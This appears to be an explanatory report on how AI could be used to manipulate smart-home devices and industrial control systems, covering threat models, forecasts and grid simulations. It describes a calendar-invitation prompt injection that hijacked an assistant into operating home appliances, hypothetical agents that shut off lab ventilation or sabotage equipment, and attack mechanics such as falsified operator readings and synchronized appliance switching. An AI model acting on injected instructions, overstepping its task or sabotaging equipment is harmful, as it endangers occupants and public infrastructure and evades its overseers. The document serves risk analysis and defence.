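# AI-enabled manipulation of smart-home devices and industrial systems: threat models and evidence

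## Connected devices, industrial controllers and the ways AI could be used against them

AI-enabled manipulation of connected equipment means using artificial intelligence to make household appliances or industrial machines do things their owners do not want. The equipment includes light bulbs, door locks and water heaters in homes, and pumps, valves and circuit breakers in waterworks, factories and power grids. Attackers do not need AI to manipulate it. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that in October 2026 intruders forced refrigerators in some 700 French shops into long defrost cycles over the internet, and there is so far no sign that AI played any part. The dispute is over whether AI could let people carry out such attacks quietly and on a large scale, and whether an AI system might carry one out on its own initiative.

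### How a command reaches a household appliance

A connected device, or Internet of Things (IoT) device, is an everyday appliance or sensor that someone can read or control over a network. Under the more exact test in *Frequently Asked Questions* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an IoT device has at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network connection. An actuator is the part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor or a heating element. The product a customer buys usually includes more than the device, such as a hub (a small box that relays messages around the home), a phone app, and the maker's servers, known as the cloud.

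A command passes through most of these parts. Amazon's documentation for companies that want their products to work with its voice assistant, Alexa, uses a kitchen light as an example. The customer speaks or changes a setting in the app, and Amazon's software turns the request into a short message containing the operation, the new brightness, the light's identity and proof of who the customer is. The message goes to a program written by the light's maker. The program checks the proof and passes the command on, usually through the maker's own cloud, and the light dims. A reply then travels back so that Alexa can confirm the change. Google describes much the same route for its Assistant, from phone to Google's cloud to the maker's cloud to the hub or the device. If a device supports a standard called Matter, Alexa can also control it locally, which is a shorter path.

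The light acts on any message that arrives by the right route with the right credentials, whoever sent it. So a person who gains control of the phone, the account or the assistant can do whatever the owner can do, and a person who gains control of the maker's cloud could in principle do the same in every home it serves. Makers can add a check. In an example from Google's documentation, the assistant may ask for a PIN before unlocking a front door.

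### How a command reaches an industrial machine

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, unlike office IT, which handles documents and email. In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST bases its account on the control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target called the set point, and an actuator makes the correction. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, motors or coolers.

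In a town's water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level, and a PLC at the pumping station reads it and starts or stops the pump, all day and without human involvement. Some miles away, operators monitor this tower and many other sites through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for overseeing and commanding many controllers at once. A server in the control centre requests readings from each site at fixed intervals, every five seconds or every minute in NIST's example, and displays them on a screen. If an operator wants the tower fuller, she enters a new set point, which the server sends to the PLC. The PLC then runs the pump to reach that level.

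An intruder can interfere with both the commands that go down this path and the readings that come up it. Changing the set point or the PLC's program alters what the pump does, while changing the readings alters what the operator believes it is doing. NIST lists false information sent to operators, including to disguise unauthorized changes, among the incidents a plant may face. Disguising changes this way is one route to covert manipulation, meaning a change to a physical process that is small enough, or well enough hidden, to escape notice while it does harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* mentions that in August 2026, researchers at the security firm Claroty demonstrated that a compromised refrigeration controller could stop cooling while it displayed false temperatures.

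Operational technology (OT) was once hard to reach from outside because it ran on isolated networks with specialised hardware. NIST describes how that isolation has shrunk as plants adopted ordinary computers, standard network protocols and remote access. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office IT, and some older systems lack even password protection. Owners often have to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead to install an update, so a flaw can stay unpatched for much longer in a plant than in an office.

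### Safety interlocks

An intruder who takes over an industrial controller does not necessarily control the safety interlock, a mechanism, often separate from the controller, that stops equipment from entering a dangerous state. In refineries and chemical works, the interlock commonly has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept such systems physically apart from the ordinary controls so that no failure in one could disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, or even combine them in a single device. This lets operators see what the safety system is doing, but it also weakens the assumption that an intruder in the control network cannot interfere with the interlock.

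Homes have interlocks too. State Water Heaters' *Residential Electronic Thermostat Electric Water Heater Use and Care Guide* (2022) describes a heater that owners can adjust from a phone. If the water gets too hot, a cut-off removes power from the heating elements, and someone has to press a red button on the heater to restore it. A separate relief valve lets out hot water to reduce the risk that heat and pressure burst the tank.

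Neither mechanism prevents scalding. The heater's factory setting is about 120°F (49°C), at which water takes more than five minutes to cause a serious burn, but its controls go up to 150°F (66°C), at which a serious burn takes about a second and a half. If the phone app accepts the same range, an intruder could make the tap water dangerous without tripping the cut-off. The mixing valves that the manual recommends at the taps would reduce this risk. Interlocks are designed with particular dangers in mind, so a command can cause harm while staying within their limits.

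### A tool, a hijacked assistant, or an agent acting unasked

AI could enter this picture in three quite different ways.

A human attacker can use AI as a tool, for example to write code or digest technical manuals. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes intruders who are currently using AI to write scripts against a common family of PLCs, including models built for safety functions. The agencies report no physical damage and judge that the intruders are scouting and preparing.

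An outsider can also hijack an assistant that its owner uses for ordinary purposes, usually through indirect prompt injection. The outsider hides instructions in material that the assistant reads, and the assistant treats them as requests from its user. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate home appliances. They tested this only on their own accounts.

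Finally, an AI agent might do harm that nobody asked for. An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with tools. In one hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to cut a building's energy bill, and it switches off the ventilation in an occupied laboratory because that saves the most money. In another hypothetical case, an agent sabotages equipment in pursuit of some aim of its own.

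It is tempting to pile these together into one growing heap of evidence that AI endangers physical equipment. I don't

 think the heap holds together, because the AI supplies something different in each case. An attacker who uses a model as a tool already has the motive, and the model contributes skill. A hijacked assistant contributes access: it already had permission to run the boiler, and the attacker needed only some simple text in an invitation. An agent that acts unasked would have to supply the motive as well, or at least something that works like one.

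The scripts in the agencies' advisory are not evidence that a model would attack a PLC unprompted, and a successful calendar trick is little evidence that a model could find its way into a factory. If a model sabotages a simulated plant on a tester's orders, the tester learns about its ability but almost nothing about its inclinations. Inclination doesn't show ability either, since an agent that oversteps its instructions in an office-software test may have no idea how a pump works. Skill matters both to a human attacker's tool and to an agent with harmful aims, so a test of skill is relevant to both. But an agent can also do damage through clumsiness, which requires little more than access.

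Defences differ in the same way. Asking the user to confirm before a window opens can stop a hijacked assistant from opening it, but it does not protect an exposed PLC from an attacker whose own script connects to it directly.

### How bad the harm could be

The least severe effect is nuisance, such as lights going off until the owner turns them back on. Nassi and colleagues rate this kind of effect as minor for the user's daily operations because the user can easily reverse it. Property damage is more severe, such as the spoiled food in the French shops. Injury is worse still, such as a scald from a water heater after someone has raised its setting. The most severe effect is regional disruption, where a whole city or province loses power or water.

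NIST describes how the last of these could happen without an attacker. In its scenario, a communications network that serves a power grid's SCADA system fails, and operators can no longer monitor or control part of the grid. A large generator goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance spreads, and the blackout reaches the refineries, pipelines and water treatment plants that depend on the grid.

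The same command can rank differently on this scale depending on how many devices receive it. Switching on one boiler is a nuisance, but switching on a very large number at once might be more serious, because a power grid has to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. Switching many electrical appliances together to upset that balance is called a load-altering attack. The attacker would probably need a botnet, which is a large group of compromised devices under one attacker's command. Severity also depends on circumstances. Nassi and colleagues rate an opened window as more serious than an activated boiler, since a burglar could climb in.

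### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that AI makes covert, widespread physical sabotage practical, while the weaker claim is that it makes known attacks easier to carry out. It is easy to mistake evidence for the weaker claim for evidence of the strong one.

The strong form of the claim requires an attack that produces a physical effect, stays hidden long enough to do harm, and reaches many sites, with AI being the reason all this became feasible. These requirements conflict, because each additional site gives somebody another chance to notice the attack. Plants also differ, and NIST observes that OT specialists and experts in the particular process often have to consult each other to understand the physical effects of a change. An attacker who wants to do subtle damage at fifty plants may therefore face that problem fifty times. The best argument for the strong form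 is that a sufficiently capable AI could do this analysis cheaply, so that a shortage of expert labour would no longer limit such sabotage. That might turn out to be right, but evidence that AI makes scripts cheaper to produce does not establish it.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA support the weak form, describing AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. These agencies are well placed to judge, but their advisory gives no measurement of the reduction. AI uplift, the difference between what an attacker can achieve with AI and what the same attacker can achieve without it, is hard to measure here because the intruders also relied on known vulnerabilities, public software libraries and PLCs that their owners had left exposed to the internet. All of these would have helped them without AI. The weak form would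 be bad news even if the strong form were false, because more people can attempt attacks that require less skill and time.

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the threat. Reasoning and forecasts can identify the steps an attack needs and any that look impossible, but they cannot show that anyone will manage the rest. Grid simulations can estimate how many appliances would have to switch together to disrupt the grid. They typically assume that the attacker already controls the appliances, and gaining that control is where AI would have to help. Experiments on products show that a particular assistant or device followed an outsider's instructions on a particular date, though the maker may have fixed the fault since.

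Tests of AI models often take place in a cyber range, a simulated network where people can try attacks without touching real systems. These tests measure a model's ability, but the results apply to real plants only as far as the range resembles them. They measure uplift, or how much the AI helps, only if somebody attempts the same task without it. Case reports involve real attackers and targets, but investigators can seldom say what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Sabotage carried out without AI provides a baseline, showing both that physical harm is possible and how much people can do unaided.

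Covert manipulation is the hardest part of the threat to assess by counting incidents, because an attack that stays hidden never becomes a case report. An operator may blame the damage on a worn bearing or a faulty sensor. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare, though it does not show that they are common either. Claims about the threat have to rest on demonstrations of how such manipulation works and how well operators can detect it.

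## Threat models and forecasts: how an attack would be prepared and scaled

An AI-enabled attack on a power station would take many steps, and AI might help a lot with one step and hardly at all with the next. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, splits hacking into its component activities and assesses how far generative AI could assist with each. The same approach works for physical sabotage, which involves extra steps because breaking into a plant's computers does not by itself damage anything in the plant.

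### Breaking in, then building the attack

In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, the industrial security specialists Assante and Lee (2015) divide an attack on an industrial plant into two stages. A kill chain lists the steps an attacker has to complete, so that defenders can find places to interrupt the attack. Assante and Lee extended the kill chain that analysts at the arms company Lockheed Martin published for office networks in 2011, because it did not directly fit attacks on physical processes.

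Stage 1 is essentially espionage. The attackers research the target, get into its network with a phishing email or a stolen remote-access login, set up a way to send commands in and bring information out, and then explore the network. Much of what they want to know about the plant may be stored on the company's ordinary office network or with a supplier, so they can learn a good deal before they reach a controller. The stage ends once they can access the control system. Attackers can skip this stage if the owner has connected controllers directly to the internet.

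In Stage 2, the attackers use what they have learned to cause a physical effect. They develop an attack for that particular installation, normally away from the plant and with stolen data, so the victim would find this work very hard to detect. They then test the attack on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy if the attack is a serious one. They install it in the plant and run it only after this testing. Assante and Lee expect that development and testing can delay the attack until long after the break-in.

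### What an attack has to achieve, and where AI could help

These stages give five conditions for judging AI's role in an attack. The attacker needs access to the equipment, an understanding of the process, a harmful change to make, a way past the interlocks and the people on duty, and, for a widespread attack, a way to repeat all this at other sites.

So far, AI has most clearly helped attackers gain access. In an assessment that looked ahead to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that attackers were "almost certainly already" using AI to research victims, look for software flaws and ways to exploit them, and trick people into letting them in. These tasks are mostly reading, writing and searching, which language models do cheaply. But if a plant's control network has no link to the outside, somebody has to carry the attack in, for instance on a laptop or a USB stick,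 and AI does little to replace that person.

Assante and Lee argue that an attacker who wants a predictable effect has to understand the industrial process and the engineering decisions behind it, including the design of the safety system. A language model could plausibly make this much faster, since it can get through thousands of pages of manuals, diagrams and controller programs. NCSC lists processing stolen data among attackers' current uses of AI. But an attacker who relies on a plant's documents will be wrong about conditions that nobody recorded, such as a valve that has been stuck half open since the spring or a pump that the night shift always runs by hand.

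Assante and Lee rate disrupting a control system as significantly easier than manipulating the process in a planned way or keeping the option of attacking again. They think that an attacker ultimately has to manipulate the process to do significant harm, such as reliably destroying a machine. AI could write much of the code for such an attack. The cost of testing is harder to reduce, because matching equipment costs money and takes time to obtain, and Assante and Lee point out that governments can watch for unusual purchases of it. A simulation might replace some of the testing, but the attacker would need to know how accurate it is, and the obvious way to find out is to compare it with the real equipment.

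An attack then has to get past defences that engineers built mainly to handle accidents. Assante and Lee, like NIST, are concerned about safety systems that are linked to the ordinary controls. AI might help someone search for settings that do damage within an interlock's limits, as with the water heater that can scald without tripping its cut-off. AI can't do much about a spring-loaded relief valve, which has no network connection. A technician who sees steam where there should be none can also switch the machine off by hand, even if the screen shows nothing wrong.

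Software has an obvious advantage over people in repeating attacks, since running fifty copies of a capable model would cost far less than training fifty teams. But more attacks also give defenders more chances to detect or stop one. Peterson, who writes about industrial security, reports a speaker's objection to the saying that an attacker only has to succeed once. The speaker argued that a targeted attack has several steps, and the defender has a chance to detect or stop it at each of them. Detecting an attack at one plant may also warn all the others.

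Apart from the NCSC's judgement on what attackers already do, all of this is argument about how AI could make attacks easier, without measurements of whether it has.

The same conditions apply to attacks on household devices, but how hard they are to meet differs greatly. An attacker needs hardly any knowledge of a boiler to turn it on, and the same command works in every home with that model. The hard parts are getting into a very large number of homes at once and causing more than a nuisance in each.

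### Multiplying the conditions

Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Suppose a capable group sets out to sabotage many plants. It has an 80% chance of gaining access. If it gains access, it has a 10% chance of understanding the process well enough, and if it does, a 50% chance of devising a change that works. That change has a 25% chance of getting past the interlocks and the staff, and a group that manages this at one plant has a 20% chance of repeating it widely. The chance of meeting all five conditions is the product:

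0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Now suppose that AI makes one of the steps certain and leaves the others as they were.

| Condition | Invented chance | Overall chance if AI makes this step certain |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 80% | 1 in 400 |
| Understanding of the process | 10% | 1 in 50 |
| A harmful change that works | 50% | 1 in 250 |
| Getting past interlocks and staff | 25% | 1 in 125 |
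| Repetition across sites | 20% | 1 in 100 |

If attackers gain access 80% of the time but then understand the system well enough to sabotage it only 10% of the time, perfect help with access raises their overall chance of success by a quarter, while perfect help with understanding makes success ten times as likely. Ten extra percentage points on access raise the overall chance by an eighth, but ten extra points on understanding double it. So AI could make break-ins far easier and still add little to the risk of sabotage, if breaking in was never the main obstacle.

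This way of reasoning has serious weaknesses. One is that its conclusion depends on inputs that nobody can check against a long record of attacks. For example, if the chance of understanding the process were 50%, repetition would be the least likely step, and help with repetition would matter most.

The steps also depend on one another. A group that can understand a process is probably better than average at devising the harmful change and getting round the interlocks. An analyst who estimates those later steps for an average attacker will therefore underestimate the overall chance of success. In the extreme case where every group that understands the process also succeeds at the next two steps, that chance rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 63.

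AI also makes the steps dependent on each other, because a more capable model would probably help with several at once. If it raised the five chances to 90%, 30%, 70%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance would be almost 5%, about 24 times what it was, even though no step would be certain to succeed. Moderate help with many steps can therefore raise the overall chance more than perfect help with the least likely step.

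Finally, the product is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If 500 groups each had an independent 1-in-500 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. AI could therefore raise the danger by increasing the number of groups that try, even if each group's odds stayed the same.

### One shared flaw, or fifty separate projects

An attacker can reach many sites by finding one flaw that thousands of identical devices share, or by taking over one cloud service that commands them. Attacking ten thousand sites then takes about as much work as attacking ten. The refrigeration attacks in Europe seem to fit this pattern. After the French incident, retailers in at least nine other countries reported similar trouble in November 2026, and the Irish chain SuperValu said the incident affected a "specific model" of refrigerator (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Nobody has confirmed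 how the second wave happened, and there is no evidence so far that the attackers used AI. Because a refrigerator at 50°C ruins food in any shop, the attackers needed to know very little about each one.

This route suits crude effects, because the change has to work without local knowledge, but such effects are usually easy to notice. Shop staff find warm freezers within hours, and a manufacturer that learns of the flaw can warn every customer at once. An intruder in a manufacturer's cloud service could in principle be subtler and run every refrigerator a few degrees too warm, but the harm would depend on what each shop stored and how often someone checked the temperature with a separate thermometer.

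The other route is to engineer a separate attack for each plant. Assante and Lee describe two cases, both from before the present generation of AI, that differ widely in how many sites they reached and how far the attack went. The makers of a spying program called Havex gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, but researchers found no evidence that they went on to Stage 2. Stuxnet, which reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, completed both stages against one target. Investigators believe the attackers had spent years collecting information on it.

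AI might narrow that gap by cutting the labour needed for each plant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert team needs five months of analysis and one month of testing on real equipment per plant. The team would need 25 years to prepare attacks on fifty plants. If AI reduced the analysis to a week but didn't change the testing, the total would fall to about five years, most of it spent on testing. The attacker still couldn't sabotage plants on demand unless AI also made the testing unnecessary.

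Many real targets lie between these routes. Thousands of plants may use the same family of PLC, which is why the scripts against Siemens controllers in the US agencies' advisory are worrying, but one controller may run a water pump and another a conveyor belt. An attacker could use a shared flaw to get into both, and perhaps to stop both, but would not learn from it how to damage either one quietly.

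### A $100 billion blackout

Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, examines what it would take for an AI-enabled attack to cause $100 billion of economic damage. He estimates that it would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $1,000 of damage per person.

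He puts this at four orders of magnitude (ten thousand times) more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. A rough check supports a gap of that size. The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 cut off about 230,000 customers, according to the programme of the SANS Institute's *European ICS Security Summit* (2016). A hundred million is about 435 times as many. The rest of the gap would have to come from duration. If the Ukrainian customers lost power for about seven hours, a week is 24 times as long, and the two factors multiply to a little over ten thousand.

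The dollar figure is less certain. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes an older scenario from Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge, in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. They put the losses at up to a trillion dollars, ten times van der Merwe's figure for a similar number of people.

Van der Merwe considers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading failure and then keep the power off while operators tried to restore it. He finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in either approach, but few attackers seem to have the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Of the five conditions, the obstacle is repetition, and attackers must meet the other four again each time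 they repeat the attack.

If he is right, an AI system that could coordinate dozens of parallel operations might be enough, but one that excelled only at a single technical task, such as finding software flaws, would not. Van der Merwe argues that AI able to bring a $100 billion grid attack within reach of less skilled people would probably pose more serious risks in other fields too. He therefore thinks the scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it.

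This conclusion is about where to set the warning threshold, and it leaves open how dangerous the grid attack itself would be. An attack that causes $10 billion of damage looks qualitatively easier to him, and he suggests that this lower level may give more useful thresholds for deciding when an AI system needs extra safeguards. This seems sensible, because a threshold that an AI system crosses only after it has become dangerous in several other ways gives little warning.

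### AI-powered malware by 2028

The NCSC made a shorter-term and more modest forecast in its annual review of November 2026. The agency thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 financially motivated criminals will use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on the UK's power stations, airports and hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files or systems and demand payment.

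Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, bases the warning on AI's ability to help people find and exploit, on a very large scale, flaws that organisations have tolerated for years, such as equipment they keep running after its maker has stopped supporting it. He says that AI has not invented new ways to attack. There is some evidence for the claim about finding flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month.

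Attackers can also use each published fix to find weaknesses in systems that have not installed it. This is a problem for industrial plants, which are slow to install fixes. But Martin adds that experts have not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered vulnerabilities. A proportionate rise in attacks is therefore still a forecast. In June 2026, however, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, estimated that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years.

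The NCSC's forecast could easily come true without anyone manipulating a physical process. For example, criminals would fulfil it if they used AI-powered malware to lock a hospital's booking system, even if ordinary malware could have done the same damage. The forecast is therefore little help in judging how much AI adds to attackers' capabilities.

An earlier warning from Horne concerns industrial equipment more directly. In ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, he calls it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI against known vulnerabilities in the older technology that runs critical infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of the same lecture from the London defence institute that hosted it, uses the weaker word "likely" but adds that the attackers would do so at scale. Both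 versions are about gaining access, and neither predicts that the attackers will understand the industrial process well enough to damage it or to hide what they are doing, as the strong claim about AI and sabotage would require.

### Warnings of wider collapse

In October 2026, Andreas Stuhlmüller, co-founder and chief executive of the AI research company Elicit, said it was plausible that within a year AI-powered attacks could target the power grid, the financial system, internet infrastructure or water supplies, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. He advises people to prepare for two weeks of major disruption, with cash, backup power and at least 14 gallons (53 litres) of water per person.

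The magazine fairly objects that Stuhlmüller has not presented evidence that such attacks will happen within the year, and that an attacker who can take over one type of internet-connected controller can't necessarily take over a grid. The French refrigerator failures that prompted the article show that poorly secured equipment can fail in hundreds of places in one night, but they are weak evidence about power stations, which have more layers of protection.

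His advice may still be sound for people who don't accept the forecast. Storing water is cheap and also helps in a storm, so it can be worth doing even if the chance of a cyberattack is small.

Other warnings take the form of future scenarios. For Axios' *The Big One* (2026), reporters asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. The argument is similar to Horne's: AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises merely by speeding up and scaling the tools that adversaries already have. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the United States in 2030 with power, banking, phones and hospitals all failing together. The think tank calls this scenario "unnervingly plausible" given recent advances in AI.

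Stories like these are useful to planners, who need to know that a hospital's ventilators depend on the grid and its generators on fuel deliveries. They are flawed as forecasts because reporters ask people to describe the worst case, and the answers reveal little about how likely those people think it is. The stories also tend to begin after the attackers have met all five conditions, even though it is disputed whether attackers could meet them.

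### Reasons to expect less

Sceptics can ask why nobody has already caused a catastrophe if so much infrastructure is so badly protected. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that the threat to the grid was escalating, yet the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach.

A lack of advanced tools does not seem to be holding attackers back. In NCSC's review, 88% of the incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary from the British technology industry's trade body, reports that none of the AI use NCSC observed in real attacks made a new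 class of attack possible. If simple methods already get attackers in, better ones may not change much.

A lack of motive is probably one limit on destructive attacks. Criminals want money, and wrecking a turbine earns them none unless they can use the threat of it for extortion. Spies want lasting access, and Assante and Lee note that espionage is often worth considerably more to an attacker than destruction because that access keeps later options open. AI does not obviously change these motives, and the NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change hostile actors' aims.

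States sometimes have a motive to attack, and Horne attributes about three-quarters of the attacks on UK infrastructure to them. Van der Merwe believes that the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion grid attack, but that the prospect of retaliation or escalation holds them back outside active conflict. If so, it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from these states. Even preparing an attack is risky for a state. Assante and Lee warn that a spy who merely scans a control network can knock out equipment by accident, and the victim may take this for a deliberate attack.

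Sceptics also argue that attacks are hard to scale because plants differ, which is a strong argument where the aim is precise sabotage. An AI system can copy its software to fifty plants, but each has its own pipework, repairs and working habits. In its assessment to 2027, the NCSC judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations.

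These arguments apply to some threats more than others. Variety protects refineries much more than refrigerators. Deterrence is strongest when an attack would be an unmistakable catastrophe and the victim could identify the country responsible. It is much weaker when the damage is limited and the culprit unknown. The EU's food commissioner, Christophe Hansen, called the supermarket attacks a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply, but nobody has claimed responsibility for them. Sabotage that looks like wear and tear would give a government even less basis for retaliation.

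The small number of people who want to carry out such attacks is reassuring only while those people lack the means. If a thousand people wanted to black out a city but only ten had the skill, and AI gave the skill to a hundred, the danger could grow tenfold without anyone becoming more malicious. Nobody knows the real numbers, and this may be the most important gap in the sceptical case. The NCSC's view that making full use of AI requires a state's resources is reassuring, but it applies only to the near term.

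Arguments about motive and deterrence also assume that the attackers are people. In a planning scenario from the US think tank RAND, an AI controls water and power systems, robots and drones. Threats of retaliation might not deter such a system. But the scenario starts with the AI already in control, and the forecasts from GovAI and NCSC concern human attackers with better tools.

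## Simulations: home appliances used against the power grid

In a load-altering attack, an attacker switches many appliances on or off together. Researchers study these attacks in simulation because a test on a live grid could cause a blackout. The simulations calculate how the grid would respond to the switching.

### Why supply has to match demand

Grids can store little electricity, so any mismatch between supply and demand changes the grid's frequency, which is how many cycles the alternating current completes each second. It is normally 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and most other places. The frequency follows the speed of the heavy rotors in power stations. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, some of the rotors' kinetic energy covers the difference, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

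A standard textbook formula gives the rate at which the frequency starts to change:

df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

Here df/dt is the rate of change in hertz per second, and f₀ is the normal frequency. ΔP is supply minus demand just after the disturbance, so it is negative when appliances switch on. S is the combined rated power of the generators spinning in step with the grid. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds those generators could deliver their rated power using only the energy in their rotors. More inertia slows the change in frequency, which gives the grid's controls more time to react. Wind and solar power usually contribute little inertia, so a grid that relies heavily on them is easier to disturb.

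### 600,000 water heaters

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), the best-known study of these attacks, puts the power of an electric water heater at 5 kW. It also cites Mirai, a botnet of about 600,000 compromised devices, such as cameras and routers, that overwhelmed internet servers with traffic. If an attacker switched on that many water heaters at once, demand would rise by 3,000 MW.

Suppose this happens on a 50 Hz grid with 60 GW of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Ignoring the minus sign, the frequency starts to fall at this rate:

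50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 60) ≈ 0.31 Hz per second

On a 300 GW grid, frequency falls at only about 0.06 Hz per second. Generators automatically raise their output within seconds. Without that response, and at a constant rate, the smaller grid would fall to 47.5 Hz in eight seconds and the larger one in forty. At about that level, large European power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole system may collapse.

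Grid operators already prepare for such shocks, because suddenly losing a power station has nearly the same immediate effect on the balance of supply and demand as switching on many heaters. They normally follow the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any single component. The Texas grid, which has a peak demand of about 70 GW, goes further and always holds at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case several nuclear units fail together, according to *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019). *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) reports that Sweden plans for a loss of up to 1,450 MW.

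The water heaters would therefore slightly exceed the Texan reserve and reach twice the Swedish planning figure. That would be serious but would not necessarily cause a blackout. In April 2023 Sweden lost 2,130 MW of generation within seconds, well above its planning figure. The frequency fell to 49.3 Hz and then recovered without reaching 48.8 Hz, the level at which the grid would have automatically started to cut customers off. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker would need to control between 2 and 3.5 times the reserve that grids keep for their first response to shift the frequency by 1 Hz, which also suggests a considerable safety margin.

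### Blackouts in the BlackIoT simulations

Soltan and colleagues also examined weaknesses other than frequency, including overloaded power lines. Electricity spreads across the lines according to physical laws, so the operator can't steer it the way a network engineer steers data. A sudden rise in demand can overload a line, which then disconnects. Its share of the power moves to other lines and may overload those too, causing what engineers call a cascading failure.

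The study describes five variants of the attack. The table splits the cascading failures into two rows, and its device counts assume that each device is a 1 kW air conditioner.

| What the attacker does | Simulated grid | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches all devices on at once | Small model of western North America, 315 MW of demand | About 90,000 | Every generator disconnects within 10 seconds |
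| Switches devices on while operators restart the grid after a blackout | The same small model | 30,000 to 60,000 | The restart can fail |
| Raises demand by 1% everywhere | Poland, summer 2008, about 21 GW | 210,000 | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power |
| Raises demand in some places and lowers it in others | Poland, summer 2008 | 80,000 | 77 lines fail and 85% of demand loses power |
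| Raises demand at one end of a link between regions and lowers it at the other | Altered Polish grid, split into five regions | 60,000 | Both lines between two regions fail |
| Slowly raises demand by 5% at peak hours | Poland, summer 2004 | 1 million | Operating costs rise by up to about 20% |

The number of devices needed for an attack depends on the size of the grid. Ninety thousand air conditioners black out a grid with only 315 MW of demand, about as much as a small city might use. Soltan and colleagues put the requirement at 200 to 300 devices per megawatt of demand. A 60 GW grid would therefore require 12 to 18 million air conditioners, or about 2.4 to 3.6 million water heaters.

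Cascading failures appear to need far fewer devices. At 10 devices per megawatt, the 2008 Polish result would correspond to 600,000 air conditioners on a 60 GW grid. But this result depends heavily on how close the lines already were to their limits. The same 1% rise in demand in the 2004 model of the Polish grid disconnected one line and left nobody without power. Even a 10% rise in the 2004 model caused a smaller blackout than the 1% rise in the 2008 model. Soltan and colleagues suggest this is partly because more of the 2008 lines were already heavily loaded.

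The attack that moves demand from place to place is the most relevant to covert manipulation. Total demand hardly changes, so operators get no warning from the grid's frequency, and the attacker doesn't need to feed them false data. Soltan and colleagues add that a grid operator sees only the combined demand of many homes and can't easily tell which ones an attacker controls. A household may think its thermostat is working normally. Soltan and colleagues conclude that an attacker could try repeatedly until an attempt worked. A successful attack would not stay hidden, since investigators would look for the cause of a national blackout.

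The attack on a restarting grid would make it harder to restore power, and the week-long blackout in GovAI's scenario depends on that difficulty. The attack works in the model because operators restart a grid in small separate sections, each with little inertia. But the attacker would still need working appliances and some way to command or time them, and home routers also lose power in a blackout.

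Soltan and colleagues say that they did not fully model the controls that limit damage after a first failure, so their cascades may represent the worst case. They also point out that some devices, such as air conditioners, are poorly suited to causing a sudden shock because they take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, a delay that water heaters don't have.

### What automatic protection changes

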